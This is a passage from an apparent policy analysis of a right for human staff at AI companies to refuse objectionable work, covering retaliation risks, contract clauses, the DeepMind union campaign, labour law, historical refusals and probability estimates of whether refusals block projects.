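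| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjustly dismissed | 20–30% |
| Career harmed | 43–57% |

The ranges reflect missing information. For retaliation, the lower figure counts only confirmed cases and the higher one also counts every unclear case.

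The figure for financial motives probably understates how much rewards could help, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, starting from the 10% to 30% that US financial regulators pay. But 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher would lose by being dismissed. An employee who objected to lawful work would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

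Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker attribute the low number partly to their choice of famous cases, since an anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous. They still recommend anonymous reporting because it makes retaliation harder. An employee who refuses work can't be anonymous, because her manager has to know who isn't doing it. A right to refuse therefore depends more on rules against retaliation than a reporting system does.

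Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. This suggests that many tried internal channels without success, although a list of notable whistleblowers would rarely include people whose employer quietly fixed the problem.

The study includes only people who came forward successfully, so it can't show how they differ from colleagues who stayed silent. Nearly three-quarters of its 30 cases were American, and none involved refusing AI work. Even a representative sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way on the retaliation figure. The study is good evidence that retaliation against prominent whistleblowers is common, but it isn't a basis for predicting how often AI companies would punish objectors.

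### Shares, visas, clearances and reviews

A company can hurt an employee in ways that are hard to challenge under these laws. Often the most money she stands to lose is in her **unvested shares**, which she receives in instalments only while she remains employed. Suppose she was granted $2.4 million in shares when she joined, vesting evenly over four years, or $50,000 a month. If the company dismisses her after 18 months, she loses $1.5 million. California's maximum fine for retaliation is about the value of the shares she would receive for six days' work. A court might include the lost shares in her damages, but she could wait years for a judgment, and shares in a private company are difficult to value.

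**Work visas** create a more urgent problem. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B skilled-worker visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. If she has to leave, winning her case two years later would not undo the move. Beri and Baker propose giving whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for people who help criminal or terrorism investigations. That would not help someone who refuses work but has nothing to report. It would be simpler for the company to keep her on the payroll until her case is decided.

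An employee may need a security clearance for classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for denying one, and courts have since been reluctant to question such decisions. Federal rules forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for certain reports, but refusing to do work doesn't count as a report. She can also lose the clearance after a fair reassignment if her new work doesn't require it, which closes off later jobs.

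**Poor reviews** are probably the easiest form of retaliation to hide. A manager can call an objector uncooperative, give her a slightly lower rating and deny her a promotion a year later. Objectors at the US nuclear regulator complained of bad reviews. A single review proves little, but a company can look for a pattern. If 10% of all staff normally get the lowest rating and six of 20 objectors do, a result at least that bad would occur by chance about once in 90 times. The company should then find out whether managers are punishing objectors or the group differs in some other way.

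### Clauses and the failures they prevent

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| A written refusal that gives reasons also counts as a protected report | The company accepts the warning and dismisses her for the refusal |
| An honest objector keeps her protection even if a panel rejects her objection | Staff stay silent because they might lose |
| Contractors, applicants and former staff are protected too | The company moves sensitive testing to people without rights |
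| No contract may forbid criticism of the company's ethics or safety, and the company amends old contracts in writing | Staff have to trust a promise not to enforce a lifelong ban |
| The company may not cancel earned shares or exclude her from share sales | An objector has to buy her freedom to speak |
| Pay, employment and share vesting continue until an outside arbitrator decides a disputed dismissal | She loses her visa or her savings before she can win |
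| For 12 months after an objection, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that any dismissal, demotion or pay cut had another cause | She has to prove what her manager was thinking |
| A manager with no stake in the project reviews her work, and the company compares objectors' ratings with everyone else's each year | Managers punish her gradually through poor reviews |
| The company may not describe a refusal as a security concern, and helps her keep her clearance where the law allows | One refusal ends her career in classified work |
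| The arbitrator can order reinstatement, lost pay and lost shares | The company treats a small fine as the price of removing her |

An engineer who expects to lose her job for poor work could abuse the 12-month rule by objecting to something just to make dismissal harder. The company can protect itself by keeping honest records, since a bad review written before she objected would be strong evidence that the objection did not cause her dismissal. If her managers had avoided giving her bad reviews, the company would lack that evidence, so the rule would occasionally protect someone who deserved to be dismissed.

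## Choosing between company policy, union agreement and statute

A clause against retaliation gives an engineer little protection if her company can delete it the week after she relies on it. Whoever drafts a right to refuse therefore also has to decide whether to put it in company policy, a union agreement or a statute.

| Where the right is written | Who can enforce it | Who can withdraw it | Do staff at frontier developers have it? |
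| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company policy | Mostly the company itself | The company, usually after giving notice | No general right is publicly known |
| Employment contract | The employee | The company, but only with her consent | None is publicly known |
| Union agreement | The union, the employee or both, depending on the country | Neither side alone while it lasts | No; DeepMind staff in London want one |
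| Statute | The employee, and sometimes a public authority | The legislature | No statute covers AI work as such |

### What companies have offered

Microsoft made the best-known offer to objectors in October 2018, while some of its staff were opposing its bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep working with the US military but would support employees who wanted to move to other projects. He presented this as the help Microsoft ordinarily gives people who change teams, and he didn't promise objectors a new post, a reply by a set deadline or an appeal.

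Four months later, Microsoft workers protested a contract worth about $480 million to adapt HoloLens, an augmented-reality headset, for American soldiers. In a letter, they argued that Smith's offer ignored people who didn't know how the company would use their work. Some engineers had built HoloLens with architects and surgeons in mind before the army contract existed, so transferring to other projects couldn't undo their contribution.

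The consulting firm McKinsey lets its consultants decline to work for clients they object to. This is easy to arrange because consultants change projects every few months. An AI company could do the same for teams that adapt models for particular customers, but this would be harder for a research group that spends two years on one model. The practice protects consultants better than it protects the people affected by the firm's work. McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, for about 15 years, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $650 million to settle a federal investigation into that work.

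No frontier developer is publicly known to give its staff a general right to decline lawful work on moral grounds. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, but it is about reporting misconduct. A company could have an unpublished policy granting the right, since staff handbooks are usually private. DeepMind's staff are campaigning for such a right, so they evidently don't think they have one.

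If an AI company grants a right to refuse work only through its own policy, it could probably cancel that right later. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers that it would retrain and reassign them if it eliminated their jobs, and six years later it withdrew the promise. The Supreme Court of California held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end such a policy once it has been in force for a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned.

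One reason to write a policy is that junior engineers can't count on a manager to help them leave a project they dislike. Managers still have a fair argument against a policy. Most engineers who dislike a project can ask to move, and a manager who wants to keep them will usually help. A formal rule might produce claims that a quiet conversation would have avoided, and a government customer might worry about losing half the team midway through a contract.

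### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff want the right to conscientious objection in a union agreement, which Google could not cancel on its own. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they had asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, and had given it ten working days to agree or accept mediation. Google had signed its Pentagon contract a week earlier, though Steinhorn traces much of the campaign to concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The same unions had already brought a case over Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state tribunal for such disputes (*CAC Outcome*, 2025).

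The staff wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also asked for an individual right to refuse on moral grounds to contribute to projects. That right is probably the easiest of the demands for management to grant, because Google could excuse the objectors and keep every contract.

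CWU members at DeepMind voted on whether to ask for union recognition, and the press reported that 98% had voted for the union. The union's announcement didn't give the number of voters, so the percentage doesn't show how many employees supported recognition. Google pointed out that its staff as a whole had not voted.

On 19 May DeepMind's leaders refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the rejected request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", leaving out everything the staff had said about ethics.

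The talks did not lead to recognition, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) to compel it. By then a rival union, Prospect, was recruiting at Google. A law that took effect on 30 October gives unions a right of access to workplaces, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google had agreed to let Prospect speak to its UK staff, who number more than 7,000. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI at work.

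The staff had not yet voted on recognition when Steinhorn reported on the campaign on 1 December. The result will decide whether the unions represent about 1,200 people in London. Organisers hope that more than half of them will take part.

### How statutory recognition works

Statutory recognition is the UK procedure by which a union can compel an employer to bargain with it. The official guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out these steps for applications received since 30 October 2026:

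1. The union writes to the employer and names the group of workers it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit. The employer has ten working days to answer, and the two sides may then negotiate for another 20.
2. If they don't agree, the union applies to the CAC, an independent tribunal. At least 10% of the unit must be union members, which at DeepMind means about 120 people. A panel of three normally has ten working days to accept or reject the application.
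3. If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the unit, they have 20 working days to settle it. The panel then decides, giving priority to a unit that is compatible with effective management.
4. If more than half of the unit are members, the panel normally declares the union recognised without a vote. Otherwise the workers vote in a secret ballot, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
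5. The union and the employer have 30 working days to agree how they will bargain. If they still can't agree with the CAC's help, the panel imposes a procedure that courts can enforce.

Most applications for union recognition pass the acceptance stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). After that, the employer may not threaten or pay workers to influence the result of a recognition ballot. If it dismissed a union official for that purpose, the Committee could declare the union recognised without a ballot.

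Winning a recognition ballot has also become easier. Until April 2026, a union needed votes from at least 40% of the whole unit, which at DeepMind would have been 480 people. The government has removed that rule (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026), so a union now needs only a majority of those who vote. If 300 people voted, 151 would be enough. A union that won so narrowly would have the legal right to bargain but little power to extract concessions. After a loss, the union could not apply again for the same group for three years.

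The recognition process can be slow. If Google disputes the bargaining unit and every later step takes its standard time, the ballot will take place in late February 2027. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 and waited more than a year for the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026), which went against the union.

Google could have blocked the DeepMind application by recognising a different independent union first. The CAC must normally reject an application if another union already has bargaining rights for even one worker in the proposed unit. The agreement with Prospect covers only access, so it doesn't block the application.

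### Does ethics count as pay, hours or holidays?

Even if the unions win the ballot, Google may not have to discuss a right to refuse. The law on compulsory recognition defines bargaining as negotiation about pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else both sides agree to include. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management now relies on this definition to argue that staff can't bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on.

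The argument is strong. In an earlier case, a panel reminded both sides that it could impose bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays (Central Arbitration Committee, *Method Decision*). The unions requested nothing wider. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining over the same three subjects.

Still, the wording is somewhat flexible. The Court of Appeal allowed a union's appeal about what it covers in a dispute over rosters between the airline Jet2 and its pilots, according to Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). The DeepMind unions could ask for a rule that nobody loses salary, bonus or shares for declining a task on moral grounds, which is a claim about pay. The rule would not oblige Google to excuse anyone, but it would remove one of the most effective ways to punish a refusal.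 This approach is untested, and Google would probably argue that the rule is really a right to refuse.

Recognition would bring some other rights. An employer must give a recognised union the information it needs for bargaining and, if the union asks, consult it on health and safety. Since October 2026 it must also consult on equality, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Because British equality law protects philosophical beliefs, the unions could use these consultations to raise the treatment of people with moral objections, though Google would not have to act on what they raised.

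The unions' best chance is that Google agrees to discuss the right even though it doesn't have to. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and staff told Steinhorn that management worries so much about people leaving that it has had no layoffs in years. Some staff want to organise quickly, before the company can claim that AI can do their jobs.

British courts presume that a collective agreement isn't legally binding between the union and the employer unless it says in writing that it is. If Google did agree to one, the agreement should therefore state that the right to refuse becomes part of each employee's contract, so that she can enforce it herself.

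Management's main argument against such an agreement is that directors are accountable for which customers the company serves, while a union is accountable only to its members. Some staff want Google to help defend their country, and a union that won 151 votes would be negotiating for them too. This is a serious objection to the demand that Google drop its military customers, but it has little force against an individual right, which lets willing staff do the work. The more practical problem is that the agreement would cover only London, so Google could give the disputed tasks to colleagues in California. The London objectors would not have to do the work, but the customer would still receive it.

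### Research strikes

The campaign planned research strikes, in which staff would stop working on Gemini, but none is known to have happened. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies couldn't withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance, but she didn't suggest that one was close.

Striking over an employer's choice of customer is legally risky in Britain. The law protects strikers only after a ballot and only in a trade dispute, which has to be mainly about matters such as pay, duties or dismissal. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the FA Cup final being broadcast to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning added that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members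 from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

Another senior judge, Lord Cross, later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a contract term. But the individual right that DeepMind staff want does concern their duties, so a strike to win it would have a better chance of being lawful than a strike to end the Pentagon contract.

Employees on a partial strike can also lose all their pay. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council officer taking industrial action did all his work except answering councillors' questions. The council had warned that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed him no pay. A researcher who refused only her Gemini tasks could likewise lose her whole salary, unless she had a right to refuse them.

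### The Alphabet Workers Union and bargaining in the United States

American law gives unions more subjects to bargain about. An employer must negotiate with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. Any other lawful subject is permissive, so either side may raise it and the other may decline to discuss it. The Supreme Court drew this line in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958).

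A right to refuse is probably, in part, a mandatory subject of bargaining. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain over the effects on workers of closing part of its business, but not over the decision to close it. By the same reasoning, Google could decline to bargain over whether it sells to the Pentagon, but would have a harder time declining to bargain over how it chooses people for the work and whether it may discipline someone who says no. American newspaper unions have won a small right of this kind in many of their contracts, which let reporters keep their names off a story.

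Google recognises no union for its researchers in the United States, including the Alphabet Workers Union, which was founded in 2021 and accepts both employees and contractors of Google's parent company. The union can organise petitions, attract publicity and bring legal complaints. To force Google to negotiate, it would have to show majority support in a suitable group of employees, normally by winning an election. Researchers who count as supervisors could not vote.

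The union has made the most progress with contractors. Workers on the Google Help team secured a contract in December 2024, and the US labour board has backed their right to bargain with Google itself, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. Researchers have hardly begun to organise. Steinhorn quotes official figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are union members, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere.

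A recognised union could probably make an American company discuss a right to refuse work, but the researchers there don't have a union. Google's London staff may soon have one, though without the legal power to make Google discuss that right.

### Unions and safety in coal mines

Some of the best evidence on whether unions make dangerous work safer comes from American coal mining. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground mines from 1993 to 2010. After allowing for differences such as size, she found that union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths.

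Union mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz thought this reflected differences in reporting, so she relied on deaths and traumatic injuries, which are harder to hide. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had not found that union mines were safer. Unions were also not randomly assigned to mines, so other differences between the mines could explain part of the gap.

Union contracts in mining contain something close to a right to refuse. A miner may leave a place he reasonably believes is abnormally and immediately dangerous to him, and a union safety committee can inspect the mine. Federal law also lets miners' representatives accompany government inspectors. Morantz's results don't separate the effect of the right to leave from that of the committees or inspections.

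This evidence applies only partly to AI. A union can plausibly make staff less afraid to use safety rights they already have, and an evaluator told to cut a test short needs that support. But miners were protecting their own lives, while the people at risk from a badly tested model are mostly strangers to those who built it. AI staff also own shares that may gain value if the company releases models sooner, so a union that served its members' financial interests could favour faster releases. Mining unions can also help enforce detailed federal safety rules, whereas a union at an AI company would have far fewer rules to enforce.

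We should not expect unionising a laboratory to reduce AI disasters by anything like 29%. The worst AI accidents are also too rare for anyone to measure such a reduction.

### The French journalists' clause

A statute is the hardest of these instruments to withdraw. Britain's embryo law and Italy's law on animal experiments let staff refuse particular work. Since 1935, French law has taken a different approach, letting a journalist leave with severance pay if her newspaper changes its character or direction so markedly that staying would harm her honour, reputation or moral interests. She also qualifies if the paper is sold or closes, without having to prove moral harm.

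She receives at least a month's pay for each year or part of a year she has worked there, up to 15 months. If she has worked there for more than 15 years, an arbitration committee sets the amount.

A right to refuse lets an objector stay at the company by moving to other work. The journalists' clause is meant for people whom other work wouldn't help, because they object to what the whole paper has become. A researcher who improves a general-purpose model is in the same position, and the model clause doesn't cover her. If the company can't excuse her from working on its main product, it could at least pay her to leave.

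The French formula would pay AI staff too little. The engineer who loses $1.5 million in unvested shares if she leaves after 18 months would get two months' salary, or $50,000 if she earned $300,000 a year. A clause for AI staff would have to include some of the unvested shares, perhaps a year's worth, to make much difference to her decision.

Paid exit also doesn't stop the change that people object to. In 2023 journalists at the *Journal du Dimanche*, a Sunday newspaper, went on strike for 40 days against a new editor from the hard-right press. They lost, dozens left under a negotiated deal, and the paper resumed publication with new staff. Since 2016 French journalists have also had the right to refuse to do something that violates a professional conviction, if they formed that conviction in line with the employer's code of ethics. French law therefore protects reporters who object to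 a single article as well as those who can no longer work for the paper.

Employers complain that exit payments reward people who were going to leave anyway, and the rule on sales does allow this. Their case against a statute on refusal is stronger. AI changes so quickly that a definition of forbidden work that made sense in 2026 could be useless by 2028, and only the legislature could correct it. A national law would also put local companies at some disadvantage against foreign rivals, and a multinational could move disputed projects to an office in another country. A short statute could avoid some of these problems by guaranteeing the basic right and letting each company define the forbidden work with its staff.

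### Dividing up the model clause

A company that wants to act now can use more than one document. The right to decline work for a particular project belongs in the employment contract, so that an executive can't remove it by editing the company's policy. For staff employed at will, the contract must also say that they can't be dismissed for using the right. Otherwise the company could threaten to fire anyone who wouldn't accept a new contract that omits the right.

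The evaluator's right to withhold approval fits better in the company's published safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding on large developers, than in an ordinary company policy. If the company released a model without answering her objection, it would be breaking the law. It could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days, which it would not have to do for an ordinary policy.

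A paid-exit clause needs a trigger that both sides can check, such as the removal of a published commitment. A vague trigger like "a change in the company's values" would lead to long arguments. Under a clause tied to published commitments, every researcher who joined Google under its weapons pledge would have had a few months to leave with compensation when the company dropped that pledge in February 2025. Google would at least have had to work out what dropping it might cost.

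## Estimating whether refusals would make AI safer

If a company puts the model clause into its employment contracts and honours it, the effect on AI safety depends first on how many more people would refuse dangerous work.

### How many people would refuse

In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. Three-quarters of those who opposed the weapons work to any degree, or roughly 55% of everyone asked, said they would avoid it themselves. Of everyone asked, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation took it on.

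Industry staff seem more relaxed about military work in general. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, asked 160 AI professionals at US companies how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 4% of the people they contacted replied, so the sample may be skewed, but removing the mention of national defence from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, which is some reassurance. CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a second survey also found most tech professionals willing to work on Pentagon projects.

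The two results are compatible, because building lethal autonomous weapons is much more objectionable than working on a generic defence grant. Zhang's respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics, who risk little by promising to resign over such weapons because their universities will probably never build them.

People also refuse less often than they say they would. Only about a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven. Maven wasn't an autonomous weapon, but a dozen people is still far fewer than 31%. A right to refuse could narrow this gap, since some people keep quiet only because they fear for their jobs.

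For an ordinary defence project, perhaps 5% to 25% of the staff who could do the work would refuse it if refusing were safe. The lower figure is the share of Google's staff who signed the Maven petition, and the upper one is roughly the share of Aiken's respondents who disliked Pentagon work. The range is a guess because there is no known case to study of a frontier developer granting a general right to refuse.

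Refusals over dangerous development are harder to predict. Both surveys predate the models that now frighten the people building them. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The fear and debate Mills describes may or may not lead to refusals. Fortune quoted an AI researcher who said that more senior employees are more concerned. If so, the employees who are hardest to replace may also be the most likely to object, though they usually have the most money at stake.

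Some staff in Mills's account want the companies to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. That would weaken an evaluator's right to withhold approval of a release, because there would be no release to approve. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The model clause should therefore treat the first internal use of a new model as a release.

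### George the chemist

If an engineer refuses, her manager can say that somebody else will do the work. "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, imagines a chemist, George, who is given the same argument. George has poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to someone with no scruples who will probably pursue the research more keenly.

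A utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total good and harm they produce, should tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

If Williams is right, George has good reason to refuse, and a company has good reason to excuse people like him. But the laboratory still does its research, perhaps faster. Williams's argument therefore supports a right to refuse on grounds of conscience, but it doesn't show that refusing makes anyone safer.

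Jonathan Glover examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). Unlike Williams, he was willing to judge the matter by its consequences. He accepted that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference (Pomona College, *Making No Difference*, 2021), but he thought people reach that conclusion too quickly.

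A scientist who turns down weapons work can do useful research instead, while whoever takes the job might never have looked for useful research. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, years of deceit may make him less honest in the rest of his life. Glover conceded that these side effects might not be enough to justify refusing if the scientist was obscure, had a large family and could find no other work.

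Refusals can also spread. Glover described "spirals", in which each person's choice influences the next. For example, a party that loses votes looks beaten and so loses more. Williams doubted that George could set an example, because hardly anyone would notice what he did. An engineer on a team of 12 is more visible, since her colleagues have to cover her work and will want to know why.

Glover also considered harms that many people cause together. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, however small.

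This applies to a researcher who improves a general-purpose model that an air force also uses. Her contribution to each air strike may be tiny, but it isn't zero. But the example doesn't rebut the replacement excuse. If another bandit is waiting to replace one who refuses, the villagers lose the same lunch either way.

### When people expect others to act anyway

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to have a healthy mouse killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved many of them, but participants learned this only afterwards. When each person decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money.

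Other participants chose in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake in each group. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of participants took the money, and no group saved its mice. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to take the money.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a children's cancer charity. The share of people who chose money for themselves rose from 39.7% when they decided alone to 58.3% in groups. When the groups played again, knowing that someone had already destroyed the first donation, that share rose by another 12.5 percentage points.

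In a third version, group members chose one after another and could see what earlier members had done. While the donation was intact, about a third took the money. After somebody had destroyed it, 95% did, because refusing would have cost them €10 and achieved nothing.

A right to refuse removes much of the penalty for refusing, but it doesn't change an employee's belief that a colleague will do the work anyway. An engineer who sees two teammates volunteer for a targeting project may decide that objecting is pointless. But roughly 18% of people who were certain their choice could not save the donation still gave up the money, so some people refuse on principle whatever others do.

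The experiments probably exaggerate the problem for AI companies, because one willing person was enough to cause the harm in the experiments, while most AI projects need a team.

### Twelve people and a job for eight

Suppose 12 people have the skills for a job and it needs eight of them. Refusals block the job if at least five people refuse. If each refuses independently with probability *q*, the chance of this is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 12, of

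C(12, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(12 − *k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 12.

The result is 0.4% when *q* is 0.1, 7% when it is 0.2, 28% when it is 0.3 and 56% when it is 0.4. A right that raises the refusal rate from 10% to 20% therefore adds about seven percentage points to the chance of blocking the job, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% adds about 29. The effect of the same policy could range from almost nothing for a mildly unpopular project to very large for a hated one.

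If 60 people could do the job, even a refusal rate of 40% would almost never block it. The rate would have to reach about 87% for an even chance of blocking it. This is why a large company can usually staff a controversial project despite widespread opposition.

But people don't decide independently. They discuss the project with friends on the team and copy colleagues whose judgement they trust. The table shows what happens if whole groups refuse or accept together.

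| How people decide | Chance of blocking if each group refuses with probability 20% | If 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 people, each alone | 7% | 56% |
| 12 people in three groups of four | 10% | 35% |
| 12 people in two groups of six | 36% | 64% |
| 12 people as one group | 20% | 40% |
| 60 people, each alone | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 60 people in five groups of 12 | 0.03% | 1% |
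| 60 people as one group | 20% | 40% |

Acting together doesn't always make blocking the job more likely. At a refusal rate of 40%, three groups of four are less likely to block it than 12 people deciding alone, because a group of four can't block it by itself, as a group of six can. For the pool of 60, acting as one group raises the chance from near zero to 20% or 40%. Union votes and pledges that take effect once enough people sign are attempts to create such a group. An individual right doesn't create a group, but it makes joining one safer.

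Refusals by people in scarce roles matter even more than refusals by groups. If a release needs the approval of two particular evaluators and each refuses independently with probability 20%, at least one will refuse 36% of the time. The two anaesthetists who stopped California's execution of Michael Morales by refusing to take part held scarce roles of this kind.

### The pledge against Star Wars

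In the 1980s, American scientists attempted a mass refusal to take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed defence against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. In spring 1985 the programme's research office began recruiting university scientists and quickly received some 3,000 inquiries. That June two opponents at Cornell University, Gronlund and Wright, started circulating a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. According to Physics Today, they argued that the programme depended crucially on individual scientists taking part.

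About 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by May 1986, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. OPN, an optics magazine, reports that 57% of professors in the top 20 physics departments signed.

Yet the programme and the Pentagon as a whole were funding a growing share of physics research, and willing scientists could still take the money, even at Cornell. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes an electrical engineer there who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. A university official told Physics Today that some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban the research from campus but gave up the idea. The pledge therefore bound only the people who chose to sign it, and a right to refuse would have the same limit.

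The pledge also missed many of the scientists whose refusal would have mattered. A programme official said that very little of the research was the basic research that universities mostly do. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories usually had little control over where their money came from, and for some of them signing would have meant promising to resign. Opponents in those laboratories wrote to Congress instead. These scientists are the closest parallel to staff at an AI company, and a right to refuse could have let them join the pledge and keep their jobs.

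The pledge also had a political purpose. Its text, available from the American Physical Society, argues that taking part would give the programme legitimacy while it was seeking support in Congress. Denying it that legitimacy may have worked better than withholding labour. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and nobody built the shield he had imagined, but the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War could explain both outcomes without the pledge.

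### How refusals could prevent harm

Abuses of power usually need many people's help. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin, but many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers held a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely sees AI staff as a similar check on authoritarian government. The article cites a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that powerful AI might be able to list everyone who disagrees with a government. For now, engineers would have to build that system and keep it running.

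This argument works for extreme cases. If each person in a pool of 60 has a 90% chance of refusing, refusals block a job that needs eight of them about 75% of the time. If the chance is 40%, they almost never do. A right to refuse could therefore help stop a project that nearly everyone finds appalling, such as a secret system for tracking a president's critics, but would do little about one that divides the staff. The military contracts that AI companies have signed so far seem to divide staff.

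Refusals can also reduce harm without blocking anything, because managers can learn from them that something is wrong. The 12 people who each refuse with probability 20% block the job only 7% of the time, but at least one of them refuses 93% of the time. If the company has to read and answer that person's reasons, it may fix the system, narrow the contract or finish the test. Microsoft found out from a newspaper how an Israeli surveillance unit was using its cloud. It might have found out sooner if an engineer close to that customer had objected.

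A right to refuse makes each warning less informative. When an engineer risks her job by refusing, her manager knows that she feels strongly. With a right to refuse, he will hear weaker objections as well, but he will also hear from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Written reasons help him tell a serious warning from a minor complaint. Early warning is probably the more common benefit, since it doesn't require the objector to be irreplaceable.

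### How refusals could fail or backfire

Even when refusals make a company drop a project, a competitor may pick it up. Suppose the project would have caused an amount of harm *H*. With probability *r* a rival does it instead and causes *k* times as much harm. The refusal then reduces expected harm by

*H* × (1 − *rk*).

If a rival does the refused work 80% of the time, refusing makes AI safer as long as the rival's version is less than 25% more harmful. If a rival always does the work, refusing helps only if the rival is more careful.

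If a right to object doubled the refusal rate in the earlier team of 12 from 10% to 20%, the chance of blocking the job would rise by about seven percentage points. If an equally careful rival then took over 80% of the time, expected harm would fall by only about 1.4%. This estimate leaves out the value of any delay and of warnings.

Companies often seem to take over work that others refuse. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) argues that this is likely when a company refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI took over after Anthropic refused, and Palantir did after Google left Maven.

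It is harder to know whether the replacement is worse. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, who in 2016 defended British arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would happily supply weapons with fewer scruples. AI companies reason the same way. The researcher quoted in Fortune said the companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Every company can say this about the others, and they can't all be right. But a company that grants its staff a right to refuse is probably more careful than average, so any work it loses may well go to a less careful company.

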